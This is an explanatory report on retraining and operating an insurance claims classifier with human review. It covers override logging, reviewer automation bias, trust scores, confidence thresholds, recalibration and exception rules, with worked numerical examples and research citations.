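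An override that corrects a classifier error is ideal training material because the inputs contain the evidence for the right label. The forged receipt is a harder case. The insurer should keep the "invalid" label because it is true, and a score should reflect how often claims with the same inputs turn out to be invalid. But the form looked like any honest claimant's, so training on it won't help the classifier pick out the next forgery. That would take a new input, such as the result of a check with the shop, and the insurer would need it for every claim before scoring, not only for the claims that made a reviewer suspicious.

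The log needs separate fields for the label and the action. For example, the insurer paid the late claim even though its own terms made the claim invalid. If the log records only "paid", the next classifier will learn that late claims are valid. If managers keep making the same exception, the insurer has in practice changed its rules and should write the change down.

Reviewers can pick a reason code from a short list as they override. At ten seconds each, coding 3,000 overrides a quarter would take just over eight hours of staff time. The list needs an "other" code, and a sudden rise in its use may be an early sign of a situation that nobody foresaw. Reviewers won't code their own overrides as mistakes, so reviewer error needs a separate field for someone else to fill in after an appeal or second review. The log should also record the policy version, who the reviewer was and whether the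 proposed label was on the screen.

### A missing override is not a confirmation

With 3,000 changes in 100,000 claims, the classifier has an apparent accuracy of 97%. But nobody looked at the 80,000 claims that the insurer paid automatically. Suppose 5% of those, or 4,000 claims, were invalid, and reviewers were always right about the claims they did see. The classifier then got 7,000 labels wrong, and its accuracy was 93%. Its error rate was more than twice what the log implied. (A figure of 5% is not far-fetched. In the recession described earlier, a claim scored 0.98 is only about 96% likely to be valid.)

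Even when a case reaches a person, silence may not mean agreement. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, studied this problem at JPMorgan, for systems that sort emails or flag suspicious transactions. They note that a user who leaves a label alone may be "busy, lazy, or no longer a user of the system". Silence is even less informative when software lets people accept suggestions in batches, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports most commercial AI writing tools do. If the insurer's screen had a similar button, one click could record fifty unread claims as confirmed.

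The log should distinguish claims that nobody reviewed, claims that a reviewer opened and explicitly confirmed, and claims that a reviewer overrode. Unreviewed claims have no human label. If an insurer records them as "valid", it trains its next model on the current model's answers, and the resulting errors can build up over repeated retrains.

### Why not train on the corrections alone?

Training only on the 3,000 labels that a person actively changed would badly distort the data, even though it avoids relying on silence. For example, suppose the classifier scores 1,000 reviewed claims at about 0.8, the scores are well calibrated, and the reviewers are always right. Of these claims, 800 are valid and 200 are invalid. Reviewers would override only the 200 invalid claims, so the training set would contain all of those and none of the valid ones. The next model would learn that such claims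 are always invalid.

Giving overrides extra weight has a similar but milder effect. If each override counts five times, the 200 invalid claims count as 1,000, against 800 valid ones. The model would learn that 56% of such claims are invalid instead of 20%.

Training on all 20,000 reviewed claims, whether or not the reviewer changed the decision, avoids this fault. The insurer chose those claims by their scores, which depend only on the inputs X, so P(Y | X) is the same among them as among all claims. Overrides also depend on the label Y, so selecting by override changes P(Y | X). The reviewed claims still include too many difficult cases and almost no easy ones, so a model trained only on them would have to extrapolate to the claims that the insurer pays automatically. The insurer can avoid this by having people judge a random sample of those claims and adding them to the training data.

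### Reviewers who see the classifier's answer

Real reviewers don't correct every wrong label they see, although this section has assumed so far that they do. One reason is that they usually see the proposed label before they decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Anchoring is a related effect in which people's answers stay close to the first plausible answer they see.

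*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 medical students and recent graduates, who each spent about eight hours annotating hospital notes. They had to mark every passage that mentioned a medical concept and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard terms. In the second half of the study, software had already marked and labelled the easier passages for most participants. About 15% of its labels were wrong.

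The participants accepted correct suggestions more than 99% of the time. When the suggested label was wrong, the median participant accepted it 17% of the time. For a patient with a persistent cough, for example, the software proposed "persistence", a term for mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. One participant accepted 8% of wrong labels and another 58%, but the difference did not reflect skill, since the person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average in the first half of the study, when labels were not pre-filled. Flags that marked some suggestions as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

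If the insurer's reviewers also missed 17% of wrong labels, and all their changes were right, 3,000 changes would imply about 3,600 wrong labels among the reviewed claims. The classifier's accuracy would then be 92.4% instead of 93%. In this example, far more errors go undetected because nobody reviewed the claim than because a reviewer missed them.

Participants in the study also took less initiative when they received suggestions. The software left the harder passages unmarked, and the median participant with suggestions found 58% of them, compared with 74% for the median participant without. Only three people worked without suggestions at this stage, but comparisons with each person's earlier work show the same pattern. On average, those who received suggestions found 12% fewer of the hard passages than before, while the others found 4% more. In the exit survey, everybody with suggestions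 believed that the suggestions had made the remaining passages easier to find. A claims reviewer might likewise check the classifier's suggestions but miss something it didn't flag, such as a second item on the form that the policy excludes, and no override would record the omission.

Suggestions can also make labels better. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students sorted Twitter posts by their stance on government measures against the pandemic. Seven worked unaided. Seven saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 posts that experts had labelled, and seven saw suggestions from a version that was also learning from their own answers. The table compares them on 60 test posts. (Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between the students, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

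| Group | Matched the experts' label | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| Suggestions from an updated model | 83% | 0.65 |

These results overstate how accurate the suggestions are, because the test posts came from the model's training data. On those posts, 97% of the suggestions in the fixed-model group and 94% in the updated-model group were right. On expert-labelled posts outside its training data, the model was right only 68% of the time. A student who accepted every suggestion on the test posts would have beaten the average of either group, so the students' overrides there lowered accuracy overall.

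Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude that the students stayed critical of the suggestions, partly because the students accepted around 70% of them in both rounds. But an acceptance rate does not show whether people accepted the right suggestions. The team also removed one student who spent less than a second on each post and accepted almost everything. A similar reviewer's decisions would stay in an insurer's log unless somebody looked for them.

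### Experiments with language-model suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about Covid-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When workers saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes the language model GPT-4 had assigned. When they saw GPT-4's themes, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the on-screen display.

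GPT-4 appeared much more accurate when measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels, although its answers were the same in both comparisons. In a repeat with the model Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. An insurer that checked its classifier against its reviewers' final labels could get a similarly inflated result.

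The experiment can't show which labels were more accurate, because the themes are open to interpretation and people disagreed about them even without help. Both models are now old. A newer model would probably make more suggestions worth accepting, but labels from people who had seen its suggestions would still not be an independent check.

Agreement between reviewers does not solve the problem either, because reviewers who see the same suggestion are not giving independent opinions. All five workers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked unaided, and 38% when the screen highlighted the themes in advance. Workers also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without suggestions (54 seconds), though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

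People also miss errors in tasks with a definite right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what to count.

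Corrections are therefore a biased sample of a classifier's errors. If the insurer's classifier made 100 mistakes in reading numbers and 100 in applying policy exclusions, reviewers with these catch rates would correct 82 of the number mistakes and 31 of the exclusion mistakes. Exclusion mistakes would make up half of the errors but only 27% of the corrections.

Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As Beck, Eckman and colleagues had predicted, they rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. If the insurer requires a reason code for an override but only one click for an acceptance, some reviewers will accept labels they would otherwise have changed. Asking for a short reason in both cases would even out the effort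 but take more staff time.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Attitudes towards AI mattered more, and participants who viewed it favourably missed more errors.

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowdworkers with little at stake, and professional reviewers may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used crowdworkers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar contrast when people identified aircraft with an AI's advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The rate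 also varies with the task and the screen design, so the insurer would have to measure its own rate.

Hiding the proposed label until the reviewer has decided would remove its influence on that first decision. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label text in several languages, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. In several instances, the model's answer still revealed something the annotators had overlooked. If the insurer did the same, its log would contain the reviewer's independent label as well as the final one. Reviewers would lose any time they save by starting from a suggestion, so the insurer might do this only for a random share of claims.

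### The override rate as a drift alarm

The override rate is an early sign of drift but an ambiguous one, because it depends on three things that the log does not record separately. Let e be the share of proposed labels that are wrong, c the share of wrong labels that reviewers change, and f the share of right labels that they change by mistake. Then

override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f.

Suppose that 16% of the proposed labels on the 20,000 reviewed claims are wrong, and that reviewers change 83% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones. They correct 2,656 errors and introduce 336 new ones, for a total of about 3,000 overrides. Although reviewers change only 2% of the right labels, these mistakes make up 11% of all overrides because there are so many more right labels than wrong ones.

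Now suppose that drift raises the share of wrong labels to 19%, while reviewers grow more trusting and catch only 70% of them. They correct 2,660 errors and introduce 324. Overrides again total about 3,000, so a chart of the override rate would show almost no change, even though the number of wrong labels that reviewers miss has more than doubled, from 544 to 1,140.

The override rate can also change while the classifier stays the same. If the insurer raises its confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, reviewers might receive another 10,000 claims, most of them easy. If the classifier is wrong on 750 of these, roughly what their scores imply, and reviewers correct all 750 errors, the rate falls from 15% to 12.5%. A new team of reviewers or news of an expensive mistake could also change the rate.

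The signal from overrides may be weakest just after the bicycle clause takes effect, when the insurer needs it most. The classifier's new errors are then all failures to apply a rule, and participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught only 31% of errors of that type.

Breaking down the override rate by reviewer and type of claim is more informative than looking at the total. If every reviewer starts to override the classifier on bicycle claims and cites a policy change, the classifier is probably out of date. If one reviewer's overrides rise on all kinds of claim, the reviewer is more likely to be the cause. Levy and colleagues propose planting some wrong suggestions and telling people when they accept one, to keep them alert. This would also give the insurer a direct estimate of c, but the insurer would have to reverse any planted error before it paid a claim.

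### Which reviewers should the classifier learn from?

Some reviewers make more mistakes than others, and an organisation may want to leave their labels out of the training set. If several people labelled each case, it could compare them with one another. In most offices, each case goes to one person. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, a paper they first presented at a 2019 workshop, proposed a trust score for this situation:

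trust score = (number of times the reviewer's label matched the classifier's) / (number of labels the reviewer gave).

After each round of feedback, the classifier trains only on labels from reviewers who score above a threshold. The threshold is either the team's average score or a fixed value, which was 0.3 in the experiments.

The JPMorgan team tested both rules on simulated teams of five reviewers, using newsgroup emails in four categories and Reuters news articles in ten. Reliable reviewers always gave the true label, noisy reviewers chose one at random, and confused reviewers consistently mistook some labels for others, as a new employee might after misunderstanding a category.

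One noisy reviewer in five did almost no harm, probably because random mistakes don't teach the classifier any consistent pattern. With four noisy reviewers in five, the fixed limit clearly helped on the Reuters articles but hardly at all on the emails. A single confused reviewer did much more damage, and the above-average rule repaired most of it. On the Reuters articles, the rule matched a benchmark trained only on reliable reviewers' labels. It fell short of the benchmark on the emails, and occasionally did worse than using everybody's labels. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the classifier's own early errors lowered the scores of some reliable reviewers. Without those reviewers' labels, the classifier could not correct the errors, and the scores stayed low.

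Drift could cause this failure in a team that had been working well. The calculation below is this report's own. The paper's simulated reviewers all answered from the true label, so none of them accepted the classifier's proposals without checking them.

Suppose drift has reduced the classifier's accuracy to 60%. A perfect reviewer then agrees with it 60% of the time and gets a trust score of 0.6, while a reviewer who accepts everything gets 1.0. In a team of four perfect reviewers and one who accepts everything, the average score is 0.68, so a rule that keeps only above-average reviewers drops the four perfect ones. The next model then trains only on labels that the current one proposed.

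The problem does not require drift. If the classifier is right with probability a, and a reviewer changes a share c of its wrong labels and none of its right ones, then

trust score = 1 − (1 − a)c.

Because the score measures agreement with the classifier, reviewers score lower the more errors they catch. If the classifier is 95% accurate, a perfect reviewer scores 0.95 and one who accepts everything scores 1.0. The gap grows as drift makes the classifier less accurate. A fixed limit of 0.3 would keep both reviewers, and raising it would remove the perfect one first. Reviewers such as a bicycle specialist after 1 July also score lower because they handle the cases the classifier most often gets wrong. The score can identify people who answer at random, since with four labels they would match the classifier only about a quarter of the time. To find people who accept too much, the insurer needs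 to check their decisions against something other than the classifier's answers, such as planted errors or the results of appeals.

*SURF* presents a later method by the same team, which treats the classifier as one more fallible user. It builds on an algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for combining several people's labels on the same cases. For each person, the algorithm estimates π(l, m), the probability that the person answers m when the true label is l. It starts with a guess at the true labels, estimates each person's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

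Dawid and Skene assumed that people make their errors independently. If a silent user counts as agreeing with the classifier, that assumption fails, because the classifier's mistakes appear again in the answers of everybody who was too busy to respond. SURF adds a "busyness" probability ε for each user. When the true label is l and the classifier has proposed m, the chance that the log shows m for that user is

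ε + (1 − ε)π(l, m).

A user who often leaves a label unchanged despite other evidence against it gets a high ε, and the algorithm then gives little weight to the fact that this user didn't change a label.

The team tested SURF on simulated labels for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. In one setting, the classifier was wrong half the time and five users received each image. Users ignored images 40% of the time and, when they responded, were wrong a quarter of the time. SURF recovered 97% of the true labels, while a majority vote recovered 69% and the original Dawid–Skene algorithm 67%. SURF did badly when the users were much worse than the classifier. With fifteen users per image who always responded but were wrong three times in four, it recovered 58% of the labels, fewer than the 75% that the classifier got right by itself.

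A user with a high ε behaves like a reviewer who accepts everything, so SURF can discount the people whom the trust score would favour. But it needs several people to see each case. The insurer sends each claim to one reviewer, though it could send a few hundred claims a quarter to five reviewers each and use those to estimate the reviewers' habits. SURF also assumes that a user is equally likely to be busy for every case. If all the reviewers tend to miss the same policy exclusion, SURF will count their silence on it as agreement.

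## How are confidence thresholds and exception rules updated?

The insurer pays a claim automatically if its score is at least 0.90. That threshold suited the incumbent, but the candidate may need a different one. The exception rules also need revision as policies change and the classifier learns to handle cases it once got wrong. Both updates depend on the case log, which has much better evidence for some changes than others.

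### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs r and always finds the right answer, and a wrong automatic action costs w. If the proposed label has probability p of being right, acting on it automatically has an expected cost of (1 − p)w. Automation is cheaper than review when this is less than r, which means

p > 1 − r/w.

If a review costs $10 and a wrong payment costs $100, the confidence threshold is 0.90. At that score, one in ten payments is wrong, so errors cost an average of $10 per claim, the same as a review.

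If a wrong payment costs roughly the amount claimed, the formula gives a threshold of 0.80 for a $50 claim and 0.995 for a $2,000 one. A single threshold is simpler to run, but it sends too many small claims to reviewers and too few large ones.

Reviewers also make mistakes, partly because they see the classifier's answer first. If they catch only 83% of wrong labels, each $10 review prevents less harm, so the threshold becomes 1 − r/(0.83w), or about 0.88.

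Mistakes in the costs used to choose a threshold can do more damage than mistakes in the classifier's scores. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a system that flags payments for possible money laundering. Its developers at first counted every correct alert as income, because of the funds it might recover. The program that searched for the lowest-cost threshold then chose one that caught 2.7% of the suspicious payments, when another would have caught 97%. The developers noticed the absurd result and corrected the costs. An error that moved the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 would have been much harder to notice.

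### Why the old threshold may not fit the new model

The formula uses the true probability that a label is right, and a score is only an estimate of it. Suppose labels that the candidate scores at 0.90 are right 85% of the time. Paying such a claim automatically costs $15 on average, compared with $10 for a review. If the insurer keeps the old threshold, it loses an average of $5 on each claim at that score, even if the candidate ranks claims better than the incumbent.

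Scores can also be too low. If the candidate model is right on 92% of the claims it scores at 0.85, the insurer pays reviewers $10 a claim to prevent errors that would have cost an average of $8 a claim.

Retraining a model commonly changes the share of cases that score above a fixed threshold. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Feedzai, a company that scores transactions for banks. A bank might block or review every transaction that scores above 0.9. That threshold catches the riskiest 1% of transactions under the first version of the model. Under the next version, it might catch 5%, which gives the bank's analysts too many false alarms, or 0.1%, which lets fraud through.

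One cause is the mix of cases in the training set. Engineers often discard most of the common label so that the model can learn more from the rare one. Suppose the insurer keeps every invalid claim but only a share β of the valid ones. Invalid claims then look more common than they are, and the model overestimates the probability y that a claim is invalid. Correia and colleagues correct this with the formula

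corrected y = βy / (1 − (1 − β)y).

If the insurer kept one valid claim in ten, a claim that the model scores as 50% likely to be invalid is really about 9% likely to be invalid. On live data from one of Feedzai's clients, the correction reduced the average calibration error of a group of three models from 0.043 to 0.004. The correction needs no labels, but it removes only the distortion that the sampling caused.

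Scores can change even without a retrain. *KONTOGRAPH* describes a trained model whose scores were rounded slightly when it was converted to another file format to run on other systems. Because the threshold was only about 0.0004, the rounding would have raised the number of alerts by 12%, for a team that could handle 200 a day. The paper recommends comparing the decisions that two versions produce at the threshold, because the average difference in scores can look negligible.

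### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each raw score with the frequency at which predictions with that score are correct. An engineer fits a curve that maps scores to these frequencies, using labelled cases that the model did not train on.

Temperature scaling fits the simplest curve, which has one parameter, T. For a classifier with two labels, it divides the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) by T. The candidate's score of 0.90 has log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20, and the true frequency of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73, so T is 2.20/1.73, or about 1.27. A claim then needs a raw score of 0.94 to get a corrected score of 0.90. The insurer can either raise its threshold to 0.94 or correct the scores and keep the threshold at 0.90.

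Setting T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which helps when a model's scores are too extreme in both directions. This would not have fixed the recession problem, in which every claim became less likely to be valid. A claim with a score of 0.20 needed a lower score, but temperature scaling would have raised it. Platt scaling, an older method, adds a second number that can shift all the log-odds up or down.

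Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a correct label never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose the candidate's labels are right for 86% of the claims that score 0.90 to 0.92, 84% of those at 0.92 to 0.94, and 91% of those at 0.94 to 0.96, with the same number of claims in each group. Because accuracy drops from the first group to the second, the method merges them and gives both 85%. The corrected score then jumps to 0.91 at a raw score of 0.94, so the insurer should put its threshold there.

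This flexibility requires more labels. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for measuring a small error rate p to within a fraction d of its value:

n ≈ 4/(d²p).

The insurer needs about 1,000 labelled claims with scores near the threshold to measure an error rate of 10% to within two percentage points (d = 0.2). Measuring rarer errors takes far more cases. A security team needs 64,000 harmless cases to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value.

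A more accurate candidate model may still need recalibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, and that calibration got worse as their error rates fell.

The expected calibration error can also be low when scores near the threshold are wrong, because it averages over cases at every score. If 5% of the insurer's claims lie near the threshold and their scores are 0.05 too high, they add only 0.0025 to the average. An engineer should measure the gap between score and accuracy near 0.90 directly.

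### How much to automate

Coverage is the share of cases the classifier handles without human review. A lower threshold raises coverage but lets more errors through. The table shows this trade-off for the insurer, assuming the scores are well calibrated and every review finds the right answer.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong payments | Error rate of automatic payments | Cost of reviews and errors |
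|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 85% | 2,225 | 2.6% | $372,500 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 1,600 | 2.0% | $360,000 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 850 | 1.2% | $385,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 would raise costs, even though only 2% of automatic payments are wrong at 0.90. About 12.5% of the claims between 0.85 and 0.90 are wrong, so automating them costs an average of $12.50 each, compared with $10 for review. The 2% error rate is a poor guide to claims near the threshold because most of the claims behind it score close to 1.

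Some organisations nevertheless set a minimum for overall accuracy. *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Chimera, which Walmart used to sort millions of products into more than 5,000 types. At least 92% of its labels had to be right, because customers could not find products listed under the wrong type. Chimera could label a small share of products at first and more over time, since a team of people classified as many of the rest as it could.

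Other organisations set the threshold according to how many cases their reviewers can handle. If the insurer's team has time for only 15,000 claims a quarter, the insurer must lower the threshold to 0.85, which costs it $12,500 more than the best threshold would. It could compare that with the cost of hiring more reviewers.

A threshold based on capacity depends on the ranking of the scores. Feedzai uses quantile mapping to keep the number of reviews the same after an update. The software finds a new score's percentile among the new model's scores, say the 99th, and replaces the score with the one at the same percentile of a fixed reference distribution. A bank that reviews everything above a given score therefore keeps reviewing about the same share of transactions. The method needs many recent transactions but no labels.

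Correia and colleagues tested a new score mapping when they added a third model to a pair already serving one client. With the old mapping, the three models would have put about 35% too many transactions in the lowest tenth of the scale and too few everywhere else, so the client would have received too few alerts. (One caption in the paper says "too many", but the text and numbers support "too few".) With the new mapping, the scores stayed close to the reference. Feedzai estimates that it released the update ten weeks earlier because the client did not have to adjust its thresholds.

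Quantile mapping keeps the workload constant regardless of what the scores mean. If invalid claims double in a recession, the insurer will still send a fifth of its claims to reviewers and pay the rest. Correia and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a threshold tied to the probability of fraud would overwhelm the analysts during an attack. But under the cost formula, more claims are now worth reviewing, and the insurer should know that it is leaving them unreviewed for lack of staff.

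Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, instead holds the false-alarm rate constant. After each retrain, he refits the scale on harmless cases so that a corrected score of 0.5 always corresponds to a false alarm on one harmless case in a thousand. In a test on credit-card transactions, the false-alarm rates on new data were within 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. This method suits a business in which attacks change quickly but ordinary traffic does not. For the insurer, the method would fix the share of valid claims that go to reviewers, but the share of invalid claims that the insurer pays could still change.

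Even when the number of alerts stays the same, an update can change whose cases get attention. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examines hospital models that produce an alert list of fixed length. When a model gained laboratory results as an input, patients without any results fell down the ranking and off the list. Overall, the list caught 38.4% of the patients whom the hospital later admitted, compared with 35.9% for a model retrained without the new input. A separate threshold for patients without laboratory results gave them the same share of the list as under that retrained model, and the list still caught 38.1%. An insurer that adds photographs as an input could similarly check whether customers who send none now wait longer for a decision.

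### Confidence scores from language models

Software can get a confidence score from a language model used as a classifier by reading the probability the model assigns to each label or by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Many vendors do not release the probabilities, so their customers can only ask the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which stated confidence was more reliable than the probabilities for models trained on human feedback.

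Neither number is safe to use as a probability without checking. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that language models tend to be overconfident when they classify text from a few examples, and that when their confidence is above 0.9, substantially fewer than 90% of their answers may be right. The insurer automates in this range.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If the same holds for insurance claims, the classifier might be right on 95% of burst-pipe claims that score 0.90, but on only 80% of claims with the same score that turn on a subtle exclusion. A single recalibration curve would average these two accuracy rates, so the insurer would need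 separate curves or thresholds for easy and hard types of claim.

Models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence and measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from each. But the most accurate model in the study was not the best calibrated, so an insurer that moves to a more accurate model can't assume that its confidence scores are more trustworthy.

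Organisations that use a vendor's model may also face changes they did not schedule. OpenAI's moderation service scores text for categories such as violence, and OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. Customers whose policies rely on these scores may therefore need to recalibrate those policies over time.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to flag harmful prompts, before and after the language model was updated. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model and changed nothing else. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures how well a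 probe separates harmful from harmless prompts across all thresholds, never changed by more than 0.0058.

Most of the failures came from the first of two rounds of tests. The rounds differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the study can't be used to determine which kinds of update are risky. Shire and Kim kept the harmless prompts they had used to set the threshold, scored them again after the update, and chose a new threshold from the results. In the first round, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests. A customer who sees only a vendor's final scores is in a different position from one who runs a probe inside an open model, but the same remedy would work for both.

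The insurer could keep a file of a few thousand past claims whose outcomes are settled, and score them with every new version of the classifier before deploying it. If 79% of the claims reached 0.90 under the old version and 86% do under the new one, the threshold should be reviewed. The file needs updating whenever the policy terms change, or its labels will go out of date.

### The log can support lowering a threshold better than raising it

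Reviewers label only the claims below the confidence threshold, so the log can show that the threshold is too high but contains little evidence of whether it is too low.

Suppose the team is considering lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. Reviewers have already judged the 5,000 claims with scores in that range. If they found 92% of the proposed labels correct, automating these claims would cost $8 each instead of $10, and the insurer would save $10,000 a quarter.

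Now suppose the team is considering raising the threshold to 0.95. The insurer paid the 10,000 claims scored between 0.90 and 0.95 without review. If only 85% of them were valid, skipping review lost the insurer $50,000. The team can't see that loss in the log, which records only that the claims were paid and nobody questioned them.

A team that acts only on the evidence in its log will tend to lower the threshold over time, and each reduction means it collects less evidence afterward. Once the insurer automates the claims with confidence between 0.85 and 0.90, it stops getting labels for them, so it will have trouble finding out whether lowering the threshold was a mistake or later becomes one because of drift.

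The same gap affects recalibration of the candidate. Most of the human-labeled claims that the candidate scores at 0.90 or above are ones that the incumbent scored lower. The candidate may misclassify these more often than other claims it gives the same score, because the incumbent was less confident about them. A calibration curve fitted to them could therefore underestimate the candidate's accuracy on the rest. Fitting a curve only to low scores and extending it upwards is no safer, because the extension can't be checked against the data.

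Complaints reveal only the errors that the person affected notices and has a reason to report. A support ticket that goes to the wrong department usually comes back within days. But a customer whose invalid claim gets paid has no reason to complain, so the insurer learns of the error only if an investigator finds it, perhaps months later. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 payments with confidence scores between 0.90 and 0.95 were wrong, and investigators found one in ten of those errors. The log would show 150 errors, and the payments would appear to be 98.5% right. A sudden rise in such findings is a good reason to raise the threshold, but a low number doesn't show that the threshold is high enough.

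Methods that adjust the threshold automatically have the same weakness. Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set limit. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and Shire and Kim point out that scores from before a model update need not meet this condition. Adaptive conformal methods relax the assumption by moving the threshold after every outcome. A simple version for the insurer would be

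new threshold = old threshold + γ(e − α),

where α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and e is 1 if the last automatic payment was wrong and 0 if it was right. With a target of 2% and a step size of 0.001, each error raises the threshold by 0.00098 and each correct payment lowers it by 0.00002. The two balance when one payment in fifty is wrong. If errors become more common, the threshold rises until they are rare enough again.

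This works only if the insurer learns whether each payment was right. If it counts every payment without a complaint as correct, and nobody complains, the threshold falls by 0.00002 with each payment. After 45,000 payments, which take less than two months at the insurer's volume, the threshold reaches zero and the insurer pays every claim it receives.

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study a classifier that learns the true label only when it refers a case for review instead of answering. They compare it with the classifier in a given set that refers the fewest cases while making no mistakes. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, their method makes at most about T^μ mistakes in T cases and refers about T^(1−μ) more cases than that classifier. With μ = ½ and a million cases, both numbers would be around a thousand, ignoring constants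 and logarithms. They also prove that this trade-off can't be improved in general. The insurer has to pay for some reviews that turn out to be unnecessary in order to learn where its threshold should be.

The direct way to do that is to have people judge a random sample of the claims above the threshold. By Berlin's rule, reviewing about 1,000 claims scoring just above 0.90 would measure the error rate for such claims to within two percentage points. The reviews would cost $10,000, much less than the $50,000 at stake in the example.

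### Writing exception rules

When a classifier keeps making the same mistake, a hand-written rule can stop it the same day. Retraining takes longer and may not work. Walmart first ran Chimera with learned classifiers alone, but added rules because it could not reach 92% precision. For example, a learned classifier might keep labelling necklace pendants as necklaces because many necklaces in the training data have "necklace" in their titles. *Chimera* (2016), a summary of the original 2014 paper, explains that an analyst could fix this with a rule that nothing with "pendant" in its title is a necklace.

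Suganthan G.C. and colleagues give several other reasons for rules. Some knowledge, such as the fact that any product with an ISBN is a book, is easier to write down than to learn. New products have no training data. Lawyers may require an explanation of how the system classified a medicine. If a new vendor describes its clothes in unfamiliar words, an analyst can switch off the classifier for clothes until somebody fixes it. By March 2014, Chimera had 20,459 rules, and an analyst could write 30 to 50 simple ones a day.

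Large numbers of rules are hard to manage. Rules go out of date as products and product types change. When Walmart split "pants" into "work pants" and "jeans", for example, the rules for pants no longer applied. Two analysts may also write overlapping rules without knowing it. Merging the rules shortens the list but makes errors harder to trace, because an analyst has to work out which part of the merged rule failed. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues describe industry's handling of these problems as ad hoc.

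A short record for each rule would prevent much of the confusion. For the bicycle clause, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | Bicycle stolen on or after 1 July |
| Action | Send to a reviewer, whatever the score |
| Precedence | Overrides any rule that pays small claims automatically |
| Owner | Head of household claims |
| Reason | New terms exclude bicycles left outdoors overnight |
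| Expiry date | 31 December |
| Test cases | Stolen on 2 July: reviewer. Stolen on 30 June, reported on 3 July: usual process. Motorcycle stolen on 2 July: usual process |

Two rules can conflict on the same claim. If another rule automatically pays every claim under $100, the outcome for an $80 bicycle depends on which rule takes precedence. Chimera always applied rules that assign a type before rules that forbid one. Under certain assumptions, the order of rules within each group then didn't affect the result, so analysts could add a rule without studying thousands of others.

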